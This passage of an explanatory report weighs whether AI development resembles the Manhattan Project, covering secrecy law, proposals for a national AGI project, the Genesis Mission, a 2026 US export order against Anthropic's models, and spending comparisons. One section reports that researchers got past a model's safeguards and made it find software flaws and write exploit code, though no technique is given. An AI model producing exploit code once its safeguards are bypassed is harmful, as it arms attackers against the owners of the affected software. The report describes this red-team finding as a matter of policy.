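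### The mistaken race with Germany

American and British scientists thought they were racing Germany, but by early 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war, and it handed the research to a civilian ministry. Holloway cites an estimate that the whole German effort involved about a thousand people.

The Allies later interned ten leading German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded them. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* says that historians generally see the transcripts as confirming that Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project. When the prisoners heard about the bombing of Hiroshima on the radio, Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist among them, at first refused to believe that the bomb was atomic.

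The Allies could have learned sooner how far Germany was from a bomb. Ord finds it puzzling that they spied so little on the German project, given how much they feared it and how hard they worked to sabotage its supply of heavy water. An American mission searched properly for German scientists and documents only after the invasion of France. By late 1944 it had found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

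Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined only because he feared a German bomb. He left at the end of 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project. He later wrote that the authorities let him go on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. Any colleagues who shared his doubts could not discuss them with him.

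Most scientists stayed after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Secrecy doesn't fully explain why, because they had other reasons to continue, including the war with Japan and the wish to finish what they had started. But Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, had told the scientists to leave policy alone. Ord thinks this was a large mistake, because some of the best early thinking about nuclear weapons came from the scientists. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had heard the full terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them, but the petition never reached him.

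Officials also believed they had hidden more than they had. In 1944 Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to prevent an arms race. Churchill rejected the idea. Neither leader knew how much Stalin had already learned, so they overestimated what they would give away by telling him. It is still far from clear that Stalin would have cooperated.

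Bush came to doubt that the science could stay secret. In September 1945 he advised Truman that the secret lay mainly in how to build the bombs and manufacture their materials. He argued that the United States could not keep scientific knowledge from the Soviet Union without also keeping it from most American scientists.

### Born-secret law

Many of the people who set up this secrecy expected it to end soon after the war, but Congress made it permanent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "restricted data", which covered the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, the production of their materials and the use of those materials for power. Information in this category is called "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, whether or not that person works for the government. It stays secret unless officials decide to release it.

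The best-known test of the born-secret rule came in 1979, when the writer Howard Morland worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb for the magazine *The Progressive*. Morland had no security clearance or access to restricted data, according to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*. The government won a temporary order against publication but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. By suing, it had also suggested to readers that Morland was right. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the rule is compatible with free speech.

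Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* describes how the government filed secret patents during the war to try to monopolise the whole field of atomic energy. A separate law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, lets the patent office forbid an inventor to publish an invention or patent it abroad if a defence agency considers disclosure a danger to national security. A secrecy order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it. The inventor can ask for compensation, and anyone who breaks the order may lose the patent and go to prison. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s.

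The patent office can already use this power on an AI invention, but only if somebody applies for a patent. A lab that keeps its training methods as trade secrets gives the office nothing to review. A born-secret rule for AI would reach much further, since it could stop a researcher from publishing an idea that no government had ever seen.

Congress has not passed such a rule, and the serious proposals have been narrower. In a 2024 report commissioned by the US State Department, the consultancy Gladstone AI recommended that the government consider making it a crime to publish the weights of powerful models, which would restrict finished models but not ideas. The investor Marc Andreessen said the same year that officials in the Biden administration had told him they could classify areas of the mathematics behind AI, as the government had once done with nuclear physics. The conversation he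 described was private, and the administration never published such a plan.

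## Who has called for a Manhattan Project for AI, and what have governments done?

People who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" may want money, secrecy, state control or safety research, while others use the phrase only as a warning. No government is publicly known to have started a crash programme to build AGI. The United States has launched a programme that applies AI to science and set up a task force with no legal powers of its own. It also barred all foreigners from using two commercial models for eighteen days. China supports its AI companies and has proposed controls on what they may export.

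### A phrase with several meanings

Ben Goertzel, who mainly wanted funding for AGI research, claimed in the 2000s that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could reach AGI within years. He called a 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". The field gave him little support. Today's leading models are very large neural networks, which few AGI researchers favored then, so a huge budget in 2006 might well have gone to the wrong design.

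In 2019 Sam Altman told a *New York Times* reporter that the Manhattan Project had been on the scale of OpenAI, "the level of ambition we aspire to". In July 2025, while talking about GPT-5 on a podcast, he recalled the scientists who watched the first bomb test and wondered what they had done. The remark sounds like a warning, but it also advertised the model. A critic could call it "fear-based marketing", something Altman later accused Anthropic of.

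Other people wanted a Manhattan Project to make AI safe. Van Merwijk (2022), in *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, imagined dozens of top scientists starting work, with a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, when AGI is only months or years away. He wanted to work out what such a project would need, not to argue that it was likely or desirable. He concluded that money would not be enough. Leading researchers did not yet agree on what the problem was, and he doubted that even 40 of the best could solve it in a few years without a clearer plan. One reader pointed out that the bomb's designers had been much further along. They mainly needed to know how much uranium-235 a bomb required and how fast they could separate it, and could then divide the amount by the rate to get a timetable.

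The economist Samuel Hammond made a firmer proposal in *Politico* in May 2023, under the headline "We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety". As part of a safety research programme, he wanted the government to bring the leading labs together to share their plans in confidence, and to build secure data centres, cut off from the internet, for work on dangerous models.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

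Leopold Aschenbrenner did more than anyone to make a government AGI project a serious topic in Washington. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people, and says the company fired him in spring 2024. That June he published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*.

Aschenbrenner's argument starts from scaling. According to the essay's chapter summaries, reprinted in BMann Consulting's *Article*, computing power grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms add about the same gain. Together these multiply the effective computing power behind the best models by ten each year, or by 10,000 in four years. Developers also get more from a model by removing limits on what it can do, which Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling". He estimates that models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school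 student in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In his view, another jump of that size made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

He then expects AGI to automate AI research. With perhaps a hundred million automated researchers at work, a decade of progress could take a year and end in superintelligence. In *IV. The Project*, the chapter on government, he argues that superintelligence would determine the military balance. A lead of a few months could decide a war, and the whole American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.

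The rest of the argument is about why private companies could not be left in charge of such a technology:

- **Espionage:** China could steal both the weights and the algorithmic secrets, and no company could hold out alone against a determined state. Researchers would need strict vetting, constant monitoring and a secure place to work, and would have less freedom to leave.
- **Command:** no chief executive should control something like a nuclear arsenal. Courts, elections and military discipline have restrained governments for centuries, while the labs' own special boards "collapsed the first time they were tested".
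- **Safety:** rival labs would race through the most dangerous period. A single project could use part of its lead to solve safety problems, and could decide faster than a regulator.
- **Diplomacy:** only a government could form an alliance of democracies and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

Aschenbrenner therefore expected a government project by 2027 or 2028. He thought this could happen without literal nationalisation if the labs "voluntarily" merged and worked for the Pentagon, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A core team of a few hundred researchers would work at a secure site. He also wanted more oversight than in the 1940s, when even the vice president did not know about the bomb, and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's main officials.

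*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a critical retrospective on the essay, notes that he calls himself a believer in the private sector and soon afterwards demands the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. "Nationalisation" is a slightly unfair description of his contractor model, but little of the private sector would remain for researchers who worked for a merged lab under military secrecy and couldn't easily leave.

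He insisted that his main claim was a forecast, whether or not people liked it. The technical half has held up well, since AI now does a growing share of the labs' own research. The political half is doubtful so far. He expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems, to change minds in Washington. Several models broke into real organisations' systems in 2026, but the labs remain separate companies and compete harder than ever. However, his deadline has not passed, and he said that the government would be late.

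*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure a national project, asserts that Chinese spies have "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. The Linwei Ding case falls well short of showing this, since the espionage convictions did not stand. The claim is hard to check, because a successful spy would not end up in court.

### Tabarrok's reply

In July 2024 the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok accepted most of Aschenbrenner's premises but rejected his conclusion. He agreed that investment would grow enormously, that it could produce AGI and that armed forces would need AGI. All of this had once been true of electricity, which every tank and missile depends on, but no government ran a Manhattan Project for it. Steel, explosives, computing and the internet followed the same pattern. Governments buy these things but are often not the largest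 customer.

Tabarrok argued that a country can stay ahead by guarding only the last few steps of production. Electricity is easy to generate, for example, but building a B-2 bomber takes the right blueprints and engineers. He thought AI would be similar, because a model could not do much until someone gave it tools and information about the task. In an example he took from Aschenbrenner's own essay, GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in a test of real software work, while Devin, a start-up's agent that wrapped a model in extra software, solved 14–23%. On this view, the Pentagon can buy the intelligence from companies and keep its own tools and data secret, as it already knows how to do.

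The main objection is that the expensive step in AI comes first. Training a model takes scarce chips and a vast data centre, while a few engineers can write the software around it in months. Guarding only the last step would therefore do little to stop a thief who copied the weights. Events since 2024 have strengthened this objection. Claude Fable is the same model as Mythos with stronger safeguards, so the dangerous hacking ability is already in the commercial product.

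A government might also notice too late. If other companies already had enough chips and knowledge, the government would gain perhaps a year by seizing the first lab to succeed. Tabarrok still seems right that strong state interest need not lead to state ownership. So far, the American government has tried to control who may use the models but has left companies to build them.

### The commission's recommendation

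In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended first in its annual report that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. It proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies the highest priority rating, which would put them ahead of other customers' orders.

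Despite the name, this was mostly a request for money and priority, with private companies doing the work. The commission did not suggest a budget and offered little evidence for the most important claim behind the recommendation, that China was racing to AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that it was, but the report mainly documented Chinese investment in AI generally rather than a race to AGI.

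Epoch AI later estimated that a unified national project could do a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, instead of around 2030. That is roughly 50,000 times its estimate for Kimi K2.5. The project's yearly cost, as a share of GDP, would be lower than NASA's during the Apollo programme. Pooling the computing power that companies already had would by itself bring progress forward by about a year.

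Congress has not set up the programme the commission asked for. Helberg later joined the Trump administration as an under secretary of state, and in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, began calling AI a second Manhattan Project. His department soon got a different AI project from the one the commission had proposed.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials also likened the mission's scale to that of the Apollo programme.

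The mission is meant to speed up science. The Energy Department is to connect its supercomputers, its laboratories and the government's scientific data in one platform. Researchers will use it to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 problems to tackle, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. It had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. The department says it aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years.

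In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It chose the first research projects on 22 July 2026. *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four.

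Idaho National Laboratory leads the most ambitious project, Prometheus, which aims to use AI to help design, build and run a nuclear reactor. It aims to work at least twice as fast as usual and cut operating costs by more than half. It was the only project to go straight to second-phase funding, with $60 million over three years. The others have nine months to show that they merit further funding, and the director of Oak Ridge expects about one in ten to continue. Some scientists worry that this will favour quick results over basic research.

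Huxiu reports that the White House has announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments and that partners have pledged over $800 million, including $40 million in cloud computing from Microsoft and $50 million worth of access to quantum computers from IBM. Commitments are not the same as money that Congress has voted for the mission. The order created no new budget and repeatedly makes the work "subject to available appropriations", so a later Congress could shrink the mission without repealing anything.

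*AI is Trump's Manhattan Project* (Malmgren, 2026) applies the name to the mission without reservation. But the order never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It pursues many scientific goals, spreads the work over hundreds of institutions and even calls for officials to look for foreign partners. The frontier labs help but keep their own models. A government that later wanted to build AGI would find the computers, data and contracts useful, but it would still need most of the labs' researchers and far more chips.

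### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The American government came closest to treating a commercial model as a military secret in June 2026. On 2 June Trump had signed an order on advanced AI and security that seemed to rule this out. The order told agencies to design a voluntary scheme, by 1 August, for developers to consult the government before releasing frontier models, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Another firm, Alston & Bird, stresses that the order expressly disclaimed any power to require a licence. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that on 5 June Trump signed a memorandum telling security agencies to use more AI and to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries.

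On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models. An official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the ban covered foreigners living there, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had to switch both models off for everybody because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality immediately, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

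The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. Earlier controls mostly covered chips and computing equipment. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

A report from Amazon researchers prompted the ban. They had got past Fable's safeguards and made it find several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the ban kept very little from foreign hackers. However, Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on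 latest AI models* (2026) reports that an unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. The directive gave no details of the danger, so outsiders have had to rely mostly on Anthropic's account of the evidence.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic had also promised officials earlier access to new models, computing power for government tests and quick warnings about serious misuse. Some of this continued older cooperation, but HSF Kramer reasonably asks how voluntary the system really is. The government had shown that it could take a leading model off the market within hours, without owning the lab or passing a law.

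### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force on 4 October 2026 and named it the Super Intelligence Force, because he prefers that term to "artificial intelligence". The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

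The Force's job is to coordinate federal policy and consult companies, consumer groups, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure. The week before, Trump had hosted AI executives at the White House and said that they had signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves. The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It started work in mid-October on a 120-day timetable that runs into February 2027. One of its first acts was to tell the labs to report incidents and warn them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

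Nothing announced so far gives the Force a laboratory or a model to build, although putting an intelligence chief in charge of "super intelligence" sounds like the beginning of Aschenbrenner's project. The Force's members do run agencies with real powers, and after June a lab would be unwise to ignore their requests.

### What China has done

A 2017 national plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to developing *tongyong* AI, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Public money also supports the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose stated aim is AGI. However, the largest recent policy, the "AI Plus" programme of August 2025, is mostly about getting factories, hospitals and public services to use AI.

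None of this amounts to public evidence of a Chinese Manhattan Project, though a well-kept secret would leave little. Most Americans did not know about the original project, even though Stalin's spies did. Georgii Flerov was alerted to it by a sudden silence in the journals, but there has been no such silence from China's leading AI companies. They still publish weights and a good deal about their methods, which they would be unlikely to do if they were running a secret crash programme. A separate secret group could still be working alongside them.

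That openness may now have limits. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

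The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese AI through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Washington's June order did almost the opposite, shutting foreigners out of a finished service but leaving the company free to publish its methods. China's approach is closer to how governments have guarded weapons technology, and it would matter most if a Chinese lab discovered something American labs did not know.

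## Where does the comparison with the Manhattan Project hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison with the Manhattan Project holds fairly well for the size of the AI effort and its dependence on scarce equipment, but poorly for who pays for AI, who uses it and how anyone would know that the work was finished. Some well-known objections date from 2019 and 2020, when AI companies spent far less than they do now, and not all of those objections still apply.

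### The goal and the science

Martin and Halina (2019), in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, argued that the bomb project had five advantages that AI lacked: well-understood science, a narrow technical problem, a rare concentration of experts, almost unlimited state money, and urgency driven by fear of a Nazi bomb.

The Manhattan Project's problem was narrow because physicists knew that enough of the right kind of atom, packed into a small enough space, would explode. They had to make the material and find a way to pack it. After the test in New Mexico in July 1945, they knew they had succeeded. General AI has no such test. Martin and Halina point out that researchers still disagree about what would show general intelligence in an animal, and they see the same difficulty with machines.

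The comparison fails in part because a single test could show that the atomic bomb worked, while no single experiment would settle whether a system is AGI. Even a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis might not qualify. A government could choose a narrower target that is easier to test, such as a system that does AI research without human help. AI is also useful long before it reaches any such target, whereas an unfinished bomb is useless as a weapon.

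Martin and Halina's claim that very little nuclear physics remained to be done by 1942 is less convincing. Enrico Fermi's team produced the first chain reaction only in December of that year, and in 1944 Los Alamos had to abandon its first design for a plutonium bomb because plutonium from reactors split too readily on its own. Still, physicists could explain why a bomb should work before they had built one.

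AI developers are in nearly the opposite position. They can build working systems and measure how performance improves with more computing power, but they can't fully explain how the systems work. A lab can run thousands of experiments, so the lack of a theory has been less of an obstacle than Martin and Halina expected. It matters more for safety, because engineers can't calculate in advance how a new model will behave.

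The Manhattan Project's concentration of experts was a historical accident. Scientists fled Central Europe in the 1930s, many went to the United States, and most of those then worked on one weapon during the war. Today's best AI researchers are also concentrated in a few organisations, but those organisations compete. A state project would have to bring the researchers together, and a ban on foreigners like the one imposed on Anthropic's models in June 2026 would make that harder. In 1942, such a ban would have excluded many of the refugees whose work made the bomb possible.

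### Who pays and who buys

The American government was the only customer for the atomic bomb. It paid the full cost and did not need to make a profit. Private firms did much of the work, but on the government's terms. DuPont, which built Hanford and ran its reactors, accepted a fee of one dollar on top of its costs.

AI companies pay for their own research because they expect to sell the results. The economic historian Adam Tooze made this his main objection to the comparison in the *Financial Times* on 2 October 2026. He describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state industrial policy. AI, in contrast, grew out of search engines and advertising algorithms, after research spending had shifted from governments to companies. Technology companies first paid for it with their own cash and later raised money from Wall Street.

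The most important people in AI are therefore business executives with large conflicts of interest, whereas nobody had reason to suspect Oppenheimer of a commercial motive. Tooze notes that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of catastrophe and ask for slower progress, many people suspect that they want rules to protect their own companies.

In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) cites a colleague's point that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock-market crash. A sudden halt to AI investment could well cause one, which gives governments a reason unrelated to security to keep the race going.

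Tooze's contrast holds better for the 1940s than for the decades that followed. He cites an estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars. Much of it went to private contractors, who worked hard to keep the government alarmed and spending. Commercial interests therefore helped drive the nuclear arms race too, though they did not start it.

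He also points out that the first atomic bombs could destroy a city but not a civilisation. Nuclear weapons became a plausible threat to all of humanity only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. The hydrogen bomb may therefore be a better comparison for people who fear that AI could cause human extinction.

### Secrecy and scarce equipment

Physicists published the basic science of fission before the war, and the government then kept the bomb secret. The closed AI labs do almost the reverse, letting anyone pay to use most of their products while hiding how they make them. In 2020, critics could still object that AI research was much more open than wartime physics, but that difference has since shrunk, at least at the leading American labs.

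The scarcity of equipment gives defenders of the comparison a stronger argument. One reader of Maxwell Tabarrok's *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* (2024) objected to his examples of electricity, aerospace and the internet because none has a single step as difficult as enriching uranium. AI has such a step, the reader argued, because the most capable models require giant clusters of chips. A government can see and monitor such a cluster, much as it can an enrichment plant. Better algorithms reduce the size of the cluster a developer needs, so they are worth guarding too.

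Advanced AI chips come from very few places. Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is still irreplaceable, according to Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026). In their view, the United States has the best chips and models but an ageing electricity grid, while China has plenty of power and factories but lacks the most advanced chips. Leslie Groves tried to buy up the world's uranium for much the same reason that Washington now restricts chip exports.

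Every new bomb needs its own enriched uranium or plutonium, but an AI developer needs a giant computing cluster only to train a model. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips, so controls on equipment can delay a rival's training but do little to stop people from using a model that someone has already stolen or published.

### One authority or millions of users

An atomic bomb stays with the government that made it, and in the United States only the president can order its use. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the president's power with the power of a lab chief such as Sam Altman or Dario Amodei to release a model. A nuclear strike can kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, while the harm from a released model comes later, if users turn it to biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure or market manipulation. Public release also has no nuclear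 equivalent, because no government has ever given nuclear weapons to the public to improve.

Gibbons still finds the comparison useful as a warning against leaving such decisions to one person. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, most Americans are uncomfortable with that power, and some other nuclear states involve more than one person in the decision. A lab could likewise require more than one person to approve a release, but that rule has little effect afterwards if the lab publishes the weights.

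A company can let people use a closed model and still vet them, limit what the model does for them or withdraw it, as Anthropic has done with Mythos and Fable. This is closer to how governments control dangerous chemicals, which many people may use under conditions, than to how they control bombs.

The one similarity that Martin and Halina accept also concerns control. They argue that the Manhattan Project succeeded only if success means producing a working device. In the Franck Report of June 1945, physicists in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb militarily and predicted the arms race and the difficulty of international control. They were right about much of this but could not change the decision. Martin and Halina expect AI to serve existing authorities in the same way, whatever its builders want.

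So far, AI developers have had more influence than the Manhattan Project physicists did, because they run the companies and can refuse to release a model. But the June order against Anthropic suggests that they may keep this independence only as long as officials allow it.

### When would a crash programme work?

Martin and Halina asked whether AI resembled the Manhattan Project when they were writing, while Levin and Maas asked when it might come to resemble it. Levin and Maas accepted that AI research in 2020 was less mature than nuclear physics was just before the project began, but they saw no reason for it to stay that way.

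Their answer depends on what they call a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily many people can work on different parts of it at once. A problem with a small surface area needs a series of difficult ideas, each building on the last, so hiring thousands more researchers may not help. A problem with a large surface area, such as the bomb by 1942, has known parts that separate teams can solve, so more money can speed up progress.

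AI had almost no surface area before Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, because nobody had yet posed the problem clearly. At the other extreme, researchers would have answered every scientific question and would only have to build the machine. The runway begins somewhere between these points. Levin and Maas loosely suggest that a crash programme started at the beginning of the runway would cut a wait of more than a decade to about three and a half years, as with the bomb, or at most eight, as with the Moon landing.

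They considered three possibilities:

- Researchers need more basic discoveries before they reach the runway. Current methods may be missing something essential to human thought, however impressive their results.
- The field is already on the runway. The main discoveries have been made, and AGI needs mostly larger models, more data and more computing power. Either governments haven't noticed or one of them has secretly started a programme.
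- There is no runway. Progress continues without a clear route until one cheap idea suddenly turns existing systems into AGI, so a huge budget never makes much difference.

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the first of these most likely. The leading labs did not claim to have a full plan for AGI, and none had even a few billion dollars a year in funding. There were also no credible rumours of a secret American or Chinese programme. They thought a sudden final discovery would be surprising, because the bomb, the Moon landing, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider had all needed large-scale engineering. This is weak evidence, since they chose their examples from large engineering projects. The discovery of penicillin did not need engineering on that scale, although mass-producing it did.

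The runway matters because it could quickly change how governments behave. As long as no amount of money can produce AGI, states lose little by cooperating. Once they think enough money could produce it, each has reason to start before the others. A government may reason that if it can succeed, so can its rival, and begin before it is sure the science is ready. Levin and Maas describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced.

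Governments can also be wrong about the science. From 1983 to 1993, the American military research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, partly in the hope of building what people would now call AGI, but the ideas and machines of the time were nowhere near good enough.

### The six signals in late 2026

Levin and Maas proposed six signals that the runway might be near, which they admitted were rough. Most are now much stronger than in 2020.

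The weakest of the six signals is a list of well-defined problems whose solutions would together produce AGI. The labs have a working method that combines large-scale training, reinforcement learning and increasing use of AI in their own research, but they have no agreed list of what is missing. Ilya Sutskever, for example, thinks that machines still need a better principle of learning, while other researchers expect the present methods to be enough.

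They also wanted a "production function" for AGI, an estimate of how much performance a developer gains from more computing power, data or training time. This part of the roadmap is only partly known. Labs can often predict how much a larger training run will reduce a model's errors in guessing text, but they are less able to predict when the model will gain a particular skill, let alone become AGI.

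The need for large amounts of capital is the easiest signal to see. A state can buy chips more reliably than discoveries, so it can speed up a field that depends on chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that rapid growth in computing power, investment, data and energy can probably continue until 2030. It lists investor confidence, regulation and shortages of chips or power as the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

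Parallelism lets researchers try several ways around each obstacle at once. Rival labs now do this without coordinating, and each lab runs many experiments. AI agents can extend this, as OpenAI showed when it set about 10,000 of them to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. But some steps have to happen in order. A lab usually tests a method on small models before it risks a very large training run.

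Feedback is fast in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer within seconds. A full training run may take months, and some questions take longer still to answer, for example whether a model gives good advice over several years. Feedback is a strong signal if AGI depends mostly on tasks that software can check, but a large budget will save less time if AGI depends on long experience in the physical world.

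The last signal is the behavior of well-informed people and institutions. Levin and Maas thought that a lab seeking far more money would probably have found a way to use it, and that a government turning nationalistic about AI might have seen something too. By their test of multibillion-dollar funding, the field has changed completely. Governments have also become more nationalistic about AI, with the June order, the Super Intelligence Force and China's proposed export controls.

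This behaviour has other explanations, however. Charles Fitzgerald, who tracks technology companies' capital spending, counted mentions of superintelligence in their results for the third quarter of 2026 and found none at Amazon or Google (*Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Amazon instead told investors that its cloud business could reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years. Companies may build data centres because customers will pay for today's AI, without believing that AGI is close.

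The signals suggest that AGI research is at or near the point where an effort like the Manhattan Project could greatly speed it up. The evidence is mainly the flow of money and the speed of recent progress, since there is still no complete plan for building AGI. If an essential idea is still missing, much of the spending may prove premature, as DARPA's did in the 1980s.

### What would the bomb project cost now?

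Levin and Maas scaled the Manhattan Project's peak spending, 0.4% of GDP, to the American economy of 2020 and got about $80 billion a year. They described this kind of effort as effectively beyond private means. That seemed reasonable when the largest technology companies each spent somewhat more than $10 billion a year on all their research, and the computing power to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $12 million.

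Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* puts American GDP at an annual rate of $33,010 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The same calculation now gives:

0.004 × $33,010 billion ≈ $132 billion a year

BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the quarter's growth rate slightly, but the answer still rounds to $132 billion.

| Spending | Amount a year | Share of US GDP |
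|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak, scaled to 2026 | $132 billion | 0.4% |
| Meta, 2026 forecast | $135–145 billion | 0.4% |
| Microsoft, 2026 forecast | $170 billion | 0.5% |
| Google, 2026 forecast | $195–205 billion | 0.6% |
| Amazon, 2026 forecast | $220 billion | 0.7% |
| All four companies | $720–740 billion | 2.2% |

Each of the four companies is spending more than the scaled cost of the Manhattan Project, and together they are spending about five and a half times that cost. According to Fitzgerald, they spent over $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. He thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

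These figures overstate the effort to build AGI because they cover worldwide capital spending, some of which pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital spending in the third quarter. Many of the new chips will run existing models for customers rather than train new ones. Even so, if about 18% of the four companies' spending went towards developing more capable AI, it would match the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. The total also leaves out other companies and most spending on researchers' salaries.

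The AI boom may last longer than the wartime project did. A Brookings paper estimates that American spending on AI infrastructure could average 3.63% of GDP through 2032, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). This scenario includes power systems as well as data centres, and investors could lose patience long before 2032.

The claim that only a state could afford a crash programme is therefore wrong by Levin and Maas's own measure of cost. A state would also now find it harder to make a large difference by adding money, because an extra $132 billion would increase the four companies' spending by less than a fifth.

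A second measure leads to a different answer. Levin and Maas suggested that a crash programme would have ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects. Meta has the lowest capital spending of the four companies, and ten times that amount would be about $1.4 trillion a year, or more than 4% of American GDP. No company could pay that, and few governments would try outside a major war. A state could have funded the programme that Levin and Maas imagined in 2020 because private projects were so small then.

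A state still has powers that a company lacks. It can order rivals to pool their computers, require suppliers to serve it first and continue without revenue. The last power may become important if investors withdraw, because a government could keep building when the companies could not. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion over twelve months, 70% less than a year earlier. It was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter.

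Government budgets are limited too. The American government spent about $874 billion on defence in 2024 and even more on interest, according to Huxiu. A programme costing $132 billion would equal about 15% of that defence budget, but matching the four companies' spending would take more than 80% of it. For a state that wanted to lead in AI, directing the companies' spending would be much cheaper than replacing it.

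### How far could a national project scale?

In July 2025 Epoch AI used two methods to estimate what a government could achieve by pooling American computing power and spending as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did.

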